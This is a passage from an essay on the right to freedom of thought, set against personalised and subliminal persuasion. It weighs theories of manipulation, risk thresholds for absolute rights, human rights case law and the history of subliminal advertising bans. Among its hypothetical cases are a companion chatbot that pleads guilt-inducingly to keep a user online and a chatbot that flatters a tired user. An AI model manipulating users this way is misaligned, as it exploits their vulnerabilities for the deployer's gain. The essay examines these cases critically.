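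Ligthart's candidate is exploitation. International law prohibits slavery and servitude absolutely, and he sees exploitation as the wrong behind those prohibitions. He borrows three conditions from Marija Jovanovic, a scholar of modern slavery, who uses them to identify the worst forms of exploitation. The exploiter must abuse someone's vulnerability, gain excessively at that person's expense, and do so over a period of time.

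Ligthart's clearest example is an online game or social network designed to be so addictive that it damages users' mental health and finances. The coat shop fits his conditions less well. It abuses a vulnerability, but the profit on one coat is hardly excessive, and it made only one pitch. Ligthart says that adverts aimed at a passing emotional state may be too brief an influence to meet the condition about time, though a constant stream of them might slowly create a strong desire to buy and damage someone's finances. He also doubts that duration should be a strict requirement, since a single dose of a love potion would seem a clear violation of freedom of thought.

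Replacing manipulation with exploitation would change the role of consent. Shaheed treats consent as a reason to think a practice is acceptable. But nobody can consent to slavery, and when governments negotiated the Covenant they rejected a proposal to prohibit only "involuntary" servitude. If severe exploitation of the mind were treated the same way, a company couldn't escape the rule by getting users to tick a box. This would help Alegre a lot, because most people tick the box.

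To decide whether a gain is excessive, though, someone has to compare what the company gained with what the user lost. Ligthart admits that this balancing is hard to reconcile with an absolute right. It also requires evidence of the user's losses, which a technique ban is supposed to do without. He presents the idea as tentative, and for Alegre's purposes it probably works better as a description of the worst cases than as a general boundary.

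Several scholars favour two layers of protection, like those Ligthart and van de Pol suggested, with absolute protection only from the most severe interferences. Keese and Leiser (2025), in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*, would judge severity by concealment, the victim's vulnerability and the imbalance of power and information, the importance of the thoughts or mental processes affected, and the practice's frequency and duration. Unlike Shaheed, they do not include harm. They are also wary of relying on consent, because people online rarely get a meaningful chance to give it. Under their criteria, a wish for a winter coat is unlikely to count as an important enough thought, so the shop's pitch would probably fall in the lower layer, where the shop could argue that it was justified.

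### Six cases

The table roughly shows how the four accounts of manipulation apply to six kinds of influence. Several entries are debatable.

| Case | Bypasses reason? | Hidden? | Exploits a weakness? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default option in a savings plan | Partly | No | Yes, inertia | Usually |
| Subliminal flash | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Hypnosis at the patient's request | Probably | No | No | Probably |
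| Honest argument tailored to the listener | No | Perhaps the tailoring | No | No |
| Companion chatbot that pleads | Partly | Only its purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot that argues against a conspiracy theory | No | No | No | Depends on its design |

In the first case, an employer puts staff into a savings plan unless they tick a box to choose another. This is a nudge, a way of presenting options that makes one choice more likely without removing the others. The standard complaint, as The Philosophers' Magazine summarises it, is that nudges take advantage of mental shortcuts instead of engaging people's reasoning. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt denies that nudges rely on irrational processes or subvert anyone's rationality, and the philosopher Neil Levy argues that they do give reasons. A default might work as a recommendation, for instance. Douglas replies in *If Nudges Treat Their Targets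 as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too* that these defences prove too much, since they could also cover interventions on people's brains without their consent.

That is difficult for anyone who wants an absolute right. If the default interferes with thought, then a great many official forms violate human rights. If it doesn't, the reason can't simply be that it helps people save, because good results don't excuse an interference. The better reason is probably that staff can see the box and have weeks to think about it.

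A subliminal flash, an image shown too briefly for the viewer to notice, is the easiest case to condemn because the viewer has no chance to doubt it. It is harder to classify as a direct or indirect intervention, because it enters through the eyes but the viewer doesn't consciously perceive it. This assumes that the flash influences the viewer, and later sections discuss what follows if it doesn't.

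Hypnosis shows how much consent can matter. A smoker who asks a hypnotherapist to help her quit may want him to bypass her deliberate reasoning, which has failed to stop her smoking for ten years. If he used the same method during the session to make her like his political party, he would be interfering with her mind. A rule that described only the method would have to either prohibit the therapy or allow the indoctrination, so it needs a condition about consent.

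An honest argument can be tailored to the person hearing it. Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take blood pressure tablets. She knows he loves hill walking, so she tells him, truthfully, that a stroke could end it. She is using personal information to choose the most persuasive thing to say, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong. He might not realise that she chose the argument for him, but he can assess it as well as he could any other. If a chatbot gave him the same true and relevant argument, it would be odd to say that it had interfered with his mind.

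The companion chatbot is a harder case. A user types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely and begs her to stay. The plea is open, but she may not know that the company designed it to keep her online longer. If manipulation must be hidden, the plea counts as manipulation only if a hidden purpose is enough. It is easier to condemn on the other accounts, because it plays on her guilt and the company didn't choose it to help her decide when to sleep. If the software doesn't feel lonely, its claim about loneliness is also false, and a government could treat that as deception without defining manipulation.

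The EU's AI Act already bans some exploitative systems, but it might not help her. The ban covers people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation, and according to Ligthart it applies only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely. MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target* suggests that the ban could reach AI services for children that are designed to exploit their vulnerabilities. A lonely adult with a job and no disability would struggle to qualify. The Centre for Future Generations, in *Why we turn to AI systems*, objects to treating vulnerability as limited to certain groups, and points out that children's vulnerabilities don't disappear when they become adults.

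Finally, suppose a man believes that NASA faked the moon landings. A chatbot asks him why and answers each of his reasons with evidence, and after an hour he changes his mind. This is by far the biggest change in the six cases, since he may have organised much of his thinking around that belief. Thomas Douglas suggests in "Protecting Minds" (2026), a short piece about his book, that how wrong an interference is may depend on the importance of the mental state it affects, which can come from how many other mental states depend on it. Yet the chatbot's influence is among the least objectionable of the six, because the man could check its evidence and reject it. Importance can therefore help to measure how bad an interference is, but whether there was an interference at all depends on the method.

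This supports Alegre's decision to regulate techniques, but it also commits her to prohibiting some that may help people. Suppose the chatbot's developer finds that flattering the man at two in the morning, when he is too tired to think clearly, works better than giving him evidence, and switches to flattery. The man still loses a false belief, and he may be better off without it. Norton's definition might not count this as manipulation, since for her a manipulator influences people to his own advantage. Alegre would have to prohibit it even if the false belief were dangerous.

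### The question the Council of Europe left open

In February 2019 the Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted a declaration on manipulation by algorithms. The ministers warned that finely tuned, personalised persuasion below the level of awareness "may have significant effects" on people's cognitive autonomy and their right to form opinions. Alegre quotes this warning to support her proposal.

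The *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes* (2019) asks governments to hold public debates that could provide guidance on "where to draw the line" between permissible persuasion and unacceptable manipulation. It suggests that manipulation may be subliminal, may exploit vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or may encroach on the "independence and authenticity" of someone's decisions. It joins these with "and/or", so it isn't clear whether one of them is enough. If exploiting a cognitive bias is enough, a savings plan that does so is manipulation.

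The ministers also described the effects of algorithmic persuasion as "underexplored" and asked academics to study them. They still urged governments to act, which is some support for precaution. But they asked for "appropriate and proportionate measures", and proportionality is a term from the law on qualified rights. They didn't call for an absolute ban on any technique.

No agreed line has emerged since. In a 2024 report on neurotechnology, an advisory committee to the UN Human Rights Council noted that someone needed to determine what counts as an impermissible interference with freedom of thought.

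### What personalisation does and doesn't show

Personalisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation on any of these accounts. A subliminal flash is the same for everyone in the cinema, and the doctor's argument about hill walking is personal but respectable. A regulator who knows that a company adapted a message to one person therefore still doesn't know whether it interfered with her mind.

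Personalisation does show the regulator that the company collected or inferred something about the recipient, which may raise separate privacy questions. It also gives a manipulator more ways to influence her. Susser compares it to a cafeteria that rearranges itself for each customer. An ordinary cafeteria can put the salad at the front for everyone, whereas an adaptive one could put each person's particular temptation within reach. Faraoni argues that software can do this more precisely than any human persuader could, because it can learn which biases affect a person and keep adjusting as she responds. Experiments would have to establish how well current systems do this. When everyone sees a different message, it is also harder for a friend, a rival or a journalist to notice that something is wrong with it.

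In one version of the coat shop, the chatbot infers from the customer's questions that she cycles to work, and recommends a windproof coat. In another, it infers that she is feeling low and tells her that a coat would cheer her up. Both use something she never stated to sell her a coat. The first inference gives her a better reason to buy, while the second helps the shop choose a moment when she may be less able to judge its reasons. A ban on all personalised persuasion would prohibit both.

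Messages tailored to a personality profile, which Alegre proposes to prohibit, are harder to classify as persuasion or interference. A shop might describe a coat as "striking" to extroverts and "understated" to introverts. This doesn't give either group much of a reason to buy, but it doesn't obviously weaken their judgement, and a good shop assistant does much the same by instinct. The case against the shop is much stronger if it uses the profiles to find customers who give in under pressure and then shows them a countdown clock. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would have to find out what the shop does with its profiles, not just whether it keeps them.

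## Whether a technique that may not work can violate the right

Suppose an inspector finds that the coat shop does wait until its customers feel low, hoping they will be less careful with their money. She still doesn't know whether the timing affects them. Alegre would prohibit the practice anyway, on the basis of a right against interference with thought. It isn't obvious how a method that changes nobody's thoughts could interfere with them.

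### The argument, premise by premise

The case for banning the shop's technique runs roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a right against interference with their thoughts.
2. The right is absolute, so no benefit can justify an interference.
3. States must protect people from interference by companies.
4. When the shop times a pitch to a customer's low mood, it interferes with her thoughts.
5. So states must prohibit the technique, whatever its benefits and whether or not it harms anyone.

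Premise 4 is a problem even for a reader who accepts the first three premises and agrees that exploiting a low mood is the sort of thing the right forbids. It is a claim about what happens in the customer's mind, and nobody has evidence for it. If the timing changes nothing in her mind, the absolute right doesn't seem to apply.

Alegre can't show that the right covers failed interference by pointing out that it covers harmless interference. The barista who slipped an antidepressant into a customer's coffee did no harm, but the drug lifted the man's mood. If the barista had stirred in sugar by mistake, he would not have affected the man's mood.

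A technique can fail to produce the change its user wants and still change how someone thinks. The customer might brood over her awful week for an hour because of the pitch and then buy nothing, so a study that found no effect on sales wouldn't show that the pitch had no effect on her thinking. But anyone who reads a message has some thought because of it, so the inspector would have to show that the timing of the pitch affected her thinking, and not just that she read it.

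A sillier case can test attempts to close the gap. A man wants his neighbour to vote for his cousin in a local election, so he burns a lock of her hair and recites a spell to bend her will. She never finds out, and votes the way she always meant to. He clearly intended to manipulate her, since he tried to control her mind in secret, without her consent and without giving her any reasons. But hardly anybody would say he violated her human rights. Anyone who wants to condemn the shop whether or not it succeeded has to either condemn him too or explain the difference.

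### Whether the attempt is enough

Criminal law often punishes attempts that could never have succeeded. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, someone can be guilty of attempting a crime that the facts made impossible. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who believed he was handling illegal drugs, although the powder was a harmless substance like snuff. The barista with the sugar is in much the same position, and most people would want him fired.

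Lawmakers are much less willing to punish people for trying to harm someone with a spell. The German criminal code lets a court waive the punishment when someone failed to see, through gross ignorance, that the attempt could never work, and German lawyers generally don't consider purely magical attempts a crime. The American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, lets a judge dismiss a charge if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant endangers the public.

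The difference between the barista and the man with the spell seems to be danger, since the barista may find the right jar tomorrow, whereas the man will only cast another spell. A ban based on attempts would therefore still need some reason to think that the technique might work, or that the people trying it will find one that does. There may well be such a reason with AI, because a system that adjusts its pitches in response to sales is in effect trying one jar after another. A version that has no effect in March could be quite effective by June.

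But an attempt requires an intention. If software told only to maximise sales learns by itself to target sad people, nobody has attempted to exploit their mood. A ban on attempts would therefore miss much of the automated advertising that worries Alegre.

A more basic problem is that a failed attempt to violate a right doesn't violate it. A gunman who shoots at someone and misses has committed a serious crime, but he hasn't killed anyone. Legislators punish him to protect people's lives, and they could prohibit attempts on people's minds for a similar reason. They would then be choosing a policy to protect the right, and could consider the policy's drawbacks and whether a milder one would do. Alegre wanted the absolute right to rule out that kind of weighing.

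### Punishment for a thought nobody had

Shaheed's report to the UN seems to offer a better precedent, since the protection from punishment for one's thoughts applies even when the authorities guess wrong about them. In one of his examples, an Indian court accepted a form of brain imaging as evidence that a defendant had lied about their memories of a murder, and then imposed a life sentence. Scientists heavily contest the accuracy of such methods. Even if the scan couldn't read the defendant's thoughts, that would not justify the sentence.

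If a mistaken inference can violate the right, perhaps a failed attempt to alter someone's thoughts can too. But the defendant did go to prison, though for a mistaken reason, while a shop that tries and fails to sway a customer may have done nothing to her.

The precedent would fit the coat shop better if the shop charged people more when it judged them to be sad. A customer would then lose money because of a feeling the shop attributed to her, even if the shop had guessed wrong.

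Some of Shaheed's other examples do involve attempts to change thoughts. He reports that research hasn't established whether "deradicalization" and "re-education" programmes change what people think, but that states must still make sure these programmes are not coercive. He also regards conversion practices, which are meant to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, as ineffective and harmful. People who advised him argued that these practices could still violate freedom of thought because they are attempts to alter or punish thoughts by coercion.

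This is probably Alegre's best support for the claim that a technique can violate the right even if it fails. No one would say that a government had respected a prisoner's freedom of thought just because he left a re-education camp with his beliefs intact. The Human Rights Committee's phrase "intention or effect" also supports the claim.

Still, the prisoner suffered months of pressure whether or not it worked. The coat shop's customer felt no pressure, and if the timing also made no difference to her, the only thing left to object to is the shop's intention. The companion chatbot that begs its user to stay up is closer to the prisoner's case, though far milder, because the user has to resist it even if she goes to bed when she meant to. So the argument from failed coercion is strongest for techniques that people notice and have to resist, and weakest for the hidden ones that worry campaigners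 most.

### Whether disrespect is enough

Another possibility is that the shop wrongs its customer through its attitude to her. It treats her judgement as an obstacle to get around, whether or not it sells her a coat. If she found out, hearing that the trick hadn't worked would not entirely settle her grievance. This fits Klenk's view that manipulators are careless about reasons, since that carelessness lies in how they choose their methods and doesn't depend on the results.

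On this view, the man with the spell wronged his neighbour. That may be acceptable, since he treated her with contempt, but it is much harder to accept that he violated an absolute right. A more ordinary case shows why. A woman prays silently every night that her atheist brother will find God, though he has told her he finds this insulting and asked her to stop. She is trying to change his deepest convictions against his wishes, and not by giving him reasons. But if a government forbade her prayers, it would violate her own freedom of thought and religion. An absolute right against disrespectful attempts to change people's minds would therefore conflict with itself.

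Alegre could avoid this by adding that the disrespect must involve doing something to the other person. The woman only prays, while the shop searches its customer's messages for signs of sadness and uses what it finds against her. The shop does this even if the pitch fails, and it may be what the customer would most naturally resent.

But her complaint is now about the shop reading her mood, not about any change to her thoughts. It falls under either the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, where the law on inferences is unsettled, or ordinary privacy, which is a qualified right. It also would not support a ban on subliminal images in a cinema, because the advertiser there has not read anyone's mood.

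### Whether the state owes people a better environment

A technique that fails might still make it harder to think freely, because people change their behaviour when they find out about it. Shaheed cites research suggesting that people act differently when they know they are under surveillance, and reports a suggestion that thorough surveillance eventually changes what they read and think. Even if mood timing has never increased sales, someone who learns that shops listen for sadness might become guarded with every chatbot, including one she uses to think through a problem.

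Similarly, if the man tells his neighbour that he has cursed her ballot, and she believes in curses, she may well vote for his cousin. English election law has long treated threats of "spiritual injury" as undue influence on voters, and judges can apply it without deciding whether curses work.

If states have a duty to provide an environment in which people can think freely, that duty might cover these side effects. But Shaheed reports a view that this right doesn't legally oblige states to create the conditions that make people capable of thinking, and his concrete examples of the duty are fairly modest. In one, *Toktakunov v Kyrgyzstan*, the Human Rights Committee relied on a "right to freedom of thought and expression" to find that a man who wanted official statistics on the death penalty had a right of access to information held by the state.

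Even a well-established duty of this kind wouldn't justify a ban without evidence of an effect, which is what Alegre wants. Governments can improve the environment for thinking with schools, libraries or labels on chatbots as well as with bans, so they have to weigh the costs and benefits of each. They would also need some evidence that people are becoming more guarded. The case for a ban would then depend on an effect on the public in general, rather than on the customer who received the pitch.

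### Whether the risk is enough

The remaining option is to say that the shop exposes its customer to a risk of interference, and that she has a right against this even if no interference occurs. Many philosophers accept a right of this kind, according to Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024), but defining it leads to notorious puzzles. Human rights judges have sometimes taken a similar view. In *Makaratzis v Greece* (2004), police officers had shot at a driver, who was wounded but survived. The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life applied because the officers' conduct had put his life at risk.

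The risk account gives a much more plausible answer about the spell than the disrespect account does. Burning hair has almost no chance of changing a vote, so the neighbour has nothing to object to. The shop's customer may have a real objection, depending on how likely the timing is to undermine her judgement.

But it is hard to combine risk with an absolute prohibition, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. Suppose your moral theory allows you to kill a murderer to save his victims but absolutely forbids you to kill an innocent person. You can't tell whether the skier means to kill anyone or has no idea what he is doing, so you need to know how sure you must be that he is a murderer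 before you may shoot.

*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) considers three rules for applying an absolute prohibition to acts that may or may not violate it. The first forbids any act that has any chance of violating the prohibition. This would rule out almost every act, since even a sincere compliment has some tiny chance of clouding someone's judgement. The second forbids only acts that are certain to violate the prohibition, which would rule out almost nothing and would allow an unproven sales technique. That leaves the third rule, which absolutely forbids an act if the chance of a violation is above some threshold. Below that threshold, the act's benefits can count in its favour.

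Suppose the threshold is 5 percent, and each of the shop's timed pitches has a 1 percent chance of violating a customer's freedom of thought. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one violation passes 5 percent with the sixth pitch and reaches about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with the hundredth. So the rule allows each pitch considered alone but absolutely forbids sending all 100.

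Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why this is a serious problem. If each of two acts is fine whether or not you do the other, it ought to be fine to do both. He also applies the problem to criminal courts. A single trial may be careful enough to satisfy an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent, but a country that holds millions of trials can be practically certain that it will punish some innocent people. An absolutist who counts the total risk would have to close the courts.

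The 63 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong for an unproven technique. Much of the doubt about mood timing is about whether it works on anyone. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it works on everybody and a 99 percent chance that it works on nobody. Then the chance of any violation is 1 percent whether the shop sends 100 pitches or a million, each to a different customer. The expected number of violations is one per hundred pitches in either case. Yet a 5 percent threshold would let the shop send all million, and so accept a small chance of violating a million people's rights. A rule based only on the chance of at least one violation is therefore badly suited to the kind of uncertainty that worries Alegre.

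### Can an absolute prohibition survive uncertainty?

Defenders of thresholds have tried to avoid adding up risks across different people. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, base the prohibition on what an individual is entitled to object to. If a shop sends one pitch with a 1 percent risk to each of 100 customers, none can complain that her risk is too high. If it sends all 100 pitches to one customer and the risks are independent, she faces a 63 percent risk and can complain. This seems about right for AI persuasion, where a companion chatbot that tries to persuade one person every night is more worrying than an advert that many people see once.

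A risk threshold has some strange consequences, however. Huemer imagines a soldier who could end a just war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten enemy cities at random and destroy it, killing a million people. A threshold of 10 percent forbids him to shoot the man but allows him to destroy the city, since each inhabitant of the ten cities faced a risk of only 10 percent. A technology company could take advantage of a 5 percent threshold in the same way. If it picked 4 percent of its ten million users at random and manipulated them by a method certain to work, each user would have faced a risk of only 4 percent, but the company would have violated the rights of about 400,000 people.

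Lee-Stronach adds that the reply works only if the company owes its duty to particular people. If its duty is to avoid violating anyone's rights, whoever that turns out to be, the total risk matters again.

Choosing 5 percent as the threshold, rather than 4 or 6, also needs a justification. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney 2018) offers a way to derive a threshold. In its example, a man has tickets to a big game but can't remember whether he promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. Going to the game therefore gives the man an outcome at least as good as a fun afternoon only if he made no promise, while painting does so only if he did, because he then keeps his word.

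If there is at least a 50 percent chance that he promised, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and Tarsney argues that it is irrational to choose the dominated option. In simple cases like this one, the argument doesn't apply below 50 percent.

A threshold of 50 percent would seriously undermine Alegre's case, because it would allow any technique that probably does nothing. Tarsney accepts that this threshold looks far too lax for serious matters, since a judge should still worry if there is a 49 percent chance that the defendant is innocent. He presents it as a minimum, to which people can add stricter principles if they can justify them. But then anyone who wants to forbid a technique with a 5 percent chance of violating the right has to justify a stricter principle.

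Tarsney would deal with accumulating risks by judging each choice separately and ignoring the total. He suggests counting choices by what someone can control independently, and admits that this has an odd result. You may shoot two skiers with a single bullet if you could have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet was your only option. The result would be even odder in software. A company that could only switch mood timing on or off for everyone would face one very risky choice, which the rule might forbid. If its engineers added a separate switch for each customer, the company would face a million low-risk choices, and would be allowed to turn on every switch.

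Martin Smith instead questions what "risk" means, distinguishing risk as probability from risk as normalcy. On the normalcy view, roughly, a bad outcome is a risk if it could happen without needing special explanation. A spell that changed someone's vote would need a great deal of explaining, but hardly anyone would be puzzled if a tired, unhappy person bought a coat she couldn't afford because a shop approached her at the right moment. This view might appeal to a regulator who has no figures. But she would have to rely on her sense of what is normal, and experiments on persuasion exist partly because people's sense of what persuades them is unreliable.

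Huemer thinks the best solution is to give up absolutism. If a violation that is sure to happen has a large but finite weight, then a 1 percent chance of it has a hundredth of that weight, and very large benefits can outweigh either. This solves the puzzles, but it also makes freedom of thought a qualified right, which Alegre could not accept.

Lee-Stronach believes that absolutists needn't give up their view. He argues that few of them hold that an act is forbidden whatever the alternatives, and that a prohibition can depend on how an act compares with the other options. For example, the coat shop could make the same offer at a random moment and still sell coats, with less risk of exploiting a low mood. That seems a sensible requirement. But the shop would run even less risk if it never contacted anyone, so this rule would also need a way to ignore very small differences in risk.

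All of these replies have awkward results. However, they mostly concern what a person ought to do, and judges have to apply absolute rights under uncertainty whether or not philosophers have solved the problem.

### The "real risk" test for torture

The European Court of Human Rights faces this situation when a government wants to send someone to a country where he might suffer torture or inhuman treatment. Such treatment is absolutely prohibited, but it hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

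In *Soering v United Kingdom* (1989), Britain was about to extradite a young German man to Virginia to be tried for two murders, and the court there might sentence him to death. The European Court of Human Rights held that extradition would violate his rights if there were "substantial grounds" for believing that he faced a "real risk" of inhuman treatment, and that the years he might spend on death row met this test. Britain later extradited him after Virginia agreed not to seek the death penalty, so the court had applied an absolute right to treatment that never occurred.

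*Saadi v Italy* (2008) concerned a Tunisian man whom Italy wanted to deport as a suspected terrorist. The British government intervened to argue that states should be able to weigh the danger he posed against his risk of ill-treatment if deported, or that he should at least have to show that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The court rejected both arguments. It relied heavily on reports by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch of torture in Tunisian custody.

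The test is the closest thing in existing law to what Alegre needs. It doesn't put a number on how likely ill-treatment must be. A mere possibility isn't enough, but the person doesn't have to show that ill-treatment is probable, so the threshold is lower than Tarsney's 50 percent. Judges look at the risk to the individual in front of them, much as Aboodi and his co-authors recommend, and don't add up the risks to everyone a government deports. Once the risk is real, no public benefit can justify the deportation.

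The reasoning in *Saadi* doesn't transfer easily to the coat shop. The judges knew that torture happened in Tunisia and what it does to people, and were unsure only whether it would happen to Saadi. The shop's customer will certainly receive the timed pitch, but we don't know whether such pitches affect anyone. A judge who followed *Saadi* would want some equivalent of the Amnesty reports, such as experiments or the company's own tests. The spell would fail that test immediately, and mood timing might also fail it for now.

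In *Soering* the court also said that it doesn't normally rule on violations that haven't happened, but made an exception because the suffering at stake was serious and irreparable. Being influenced to buy a winter coat is unlikely to meet that description. The court has been reluctant to extend the exception even to religious persecution. In *Z and T v United Kingdom* (2006), a case about Pakistani Christians, it didn't rule out applying the exception to the article that protects thought and religion, but found it hard to imagine a sufficiently flagrant violation that wouldn't also count as inhuman treatment.

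*Soering* and *Saadi* concerned actions that governments themselves proposed to take. States only have to take reasonable steps against private threats, and in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) the court required those steps only where the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life.

The most useful part of *Saadi* for a regulator may be how it divides the burden of proof. The person facing deportation has to produce evidence of a real risk, and the government then has to dispel any doubts about it. Similarly, if an inspector had one good experiment in which mood timing impaired people's judgement, she could require the coat shop to show that its own version doesn't. Without such an experiment, she would have a mere possibility, and a ban would have to rest on precaution instead of the absolute right. The regulator would then have to weigh the drawbacks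 of banning a harmless technique against the harm of allowing a harmful one.

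## The ban on subliminal advertising, made without proof that it worked

Regulators have already banned subliminal advertising without evidence that it worked. This kind of advertising uses messages too brief or faint for the audience to notice. The bans on it are the closest existing example of what Alegre proposes.

### Vicary's claim and the first bans

In September 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced at a press conference in New York that he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Hungry? Eat Popcorn" onto the screen of a New Jersey cinema during the film *Picnic*. Each message lasted 1/3,000 of a second and appeared every five seconds. He claimed that popcorn sales rose by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent, according to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, a history written for an advertising trade body. Vicary never published the study. The cinema's manager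 told a trade newspaper that the experiment had made no difference, according to a BBC article quoted in Boing Boing's *Testing subliminal advertising (again)* (2015).

Some of the objections were much like Alegre's. An editorial in the *Saturday Review* warned how hard it had become to protect "the privacy of the human soul" (quoted in Silverglate, 1990, *Subliminal Perception and the First Amendment*). William Dawson, a congressman from Utah, thought the technique would suit a totalitarian government (Elliston, *The Subliminal Scares*). Time reported that all three national television networks denied having used it. *A virtual social H‐bomb*, a history of the controversy, calls many of the reactions "wildly overblown". The public was calmer than the commentators. In a May 1958 survey, half of the people who had heard of subliminal advertising considered it ethical.

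In November 1957 the broadcasters' national association asked its 300 member stations not to use the technique while it reviewed the matter. In its memo, the association raised the concern that people would be unable "to exercise conscious control over their acceptance or rejection" of a message, which is close to the idea of mental autonomy. But it also worried that the technique would frighten viewers and damage advertisers' credibility.

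The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, at first asked only for caution. In January 1958 Vicary demonstrated his machine to the FCC's chairman and several members of Congress by flashing "Eat Popcorn" during a film. One senator joked that he wanted a hot dog. Vicary, who hoped to avoid a ban, called his invention "a very weak persuader".

That year the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation tested the idea on a popular Sunday night programme. It flashed a message 352 times telling viewers to telephone, but calls did not increase, as the psychologist John Vokey explains in *Subliminal Messages*. About 500 viewers wrote in when asked to guess the message, and none guessed correctly. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had read about the popcorn.

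The American networks and the broadcasters' association banned subliminal advertising in June 1958, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*. Britain and Australia prohibited it too. Congress never did, because the bills introduced in 1958 and 1959 died in committee.

In 1962 Vicary told the magazine *Advertising Age* that his company had done no research beyond what it needed for a patent application, and that its data were "too small to be meaningful". This leaves no good reason to believe his sales figures. Vokey and Appel both treat it as a confession that he made up the results, but he doesn't quite say that in the words quoted.

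The American broadcasters had therefore acted as an ordinary precaution, after a failed test but before Vicary's admission, when it still seemed possible that the technique worked. At least one network, ABC, had left room to change its mind when it promised in 1957 to avoid the technique until "full and complete information" about its effects was available.

### What the rules prohibit

The FCC took a firmer position in 1974, after complaints about the words "GET IT", which someone had inserted in a Christmas television advert for a toy called Husker-Du. In a public notice, it declared subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest and wrote that "whether effective or not such broadcasts are intended to be deceptive". The FCC's manual for the public, *The Public and Broadcasting* (2008), likewise says that subliminal material is inconsistent with a station's duties "regardless of whether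 it is effective", because it is "designed to be deceptive". The federal rules still cited the 1974 notice in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*.

This reasoning avoids the problem that a technique which changes nobody's thoughts may not interfere with them. The FCC objects to the broadcaster hiding the message, so it doesn't need to show that the message affected anyone. But the FCC relies on broadcast licences, which let American stations use the public airwaves in return for serving the public interest. It can find that a station failed in that duty without finding that the station violated a viewer's rights, let alone an absolute right. An online coat shop has no such licence, so a government would have to base the shop's duty not to deceive on something else, such as consumer law.

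A federal rule on alcohol advertising comes closer to banning attempts. Silverglate quotes its definition of a subliminal technique as any device that conveys, "or attempts to convey", a message through images or sounds too brief to perceive at a normal level of awareness. A distiller could therefore break the rule even if nobody's brain registered the message.

The British wording is much broader. Rules for television advertisements prohibited any technical device that "exploits the possibility" of conveying a message to viewers, or "otherwise influencing the minds of" viewers, without their being "aware or fully aware" of it. The Communications Act 2003 uses almost the same words and applies them to programmes as well. The more natural reading is probably that a broadcaster breaks the rule by using a method that might work, even if it doesn't. But a broadcaster could argue that nobody can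 exploit a possibility that doesn't exist, so a flashed message with no chance of working would be legal.

Read literally, this wording could cover much more than hidden flashes. The coat shop's customer isn't fully aware that the chatbot waited until she felt low, so a televised version of the same trick might break the rule. Sad music in a charity appeal might break it too, if viewers don't realise how much it affects them. British regulators evidently don't read the rule that way, since charities still use sad music. The ban has survived in Britain partly because people interpret it narrowly.

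Ofcom (2019), the British broadcasting regulator, drafted its code in the light of the European Convention on Human Rights and lists Article 9, which protects freedom of thought, among the relevant provisions. But it also lists freedom of expression, privacy and non-discrimination, and the code covers subjects as varied as swearing and elections. This is weak evidence that lawmakers banned subliminal messages because they violate an absolute right.

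The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive has the bluntest ban of the three, under which commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". The article doesn't define "subliminal" or require any effect or harm. The EU's later AI Act also uses the word, but it does require harm or a likelihood of it. The directive covers advertising and sponsorship in audiovisual media, so it would not apply to a shop's text chatbot.

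### What later experiments found

Whether a subliminal message can work depends partly on how faint it is. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are only guessing what they saw. Below the lower, objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance. In an experiment published in 1898, people looked at cards from so far away that the character on each looked like a blur. They thought they were guessing, but they named the characters correctly more often than chance.

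Vokey finds no good evidence that messages below the objective threshold affect people, and he places Vicary's flashes far below it. Between the objective and subjective thresholds, people register something without realising it, but he doubts that this does much more than improve their guesses.

In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled 23 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*. He found a correlation of about 0.06 between receiving a subliminal message and choosing the product. If half of all shoppers received the message and half of all shoppers chose the product, about 53 percent of those who received it would choose the product, compared with 47 percent of those who didn't. A soft drinks company would welcome a difference that large. But the estimate is small enough that a modest number of unpublished experiments that found no effect could account for it,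 and the effect might be weaker on people watching a film, who have more distractions than people in a laboratory.

More recent experiments suggest that any effect depends on what people already want. In a 2001 experiment described in Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, hidden messages made people more likely to want a drink, but not cola in particular. The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* reports that Dutch researchers managed to promote a particular brand, but only among people who wanted a drink. The brand also had to be one people considered thirst-quenching, and the technique failed when people knew it was being used.

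If a warning stops a hidden message from working, a government could protect viewers without a ban by requiring broadcasters to announce the message, though advertisers would then have no reason to use one. It isn't clear that a warning would protect people from mood timing. A customer who knows that a chatbot looks for sadness might still find its offer harder to resist when she is sad.

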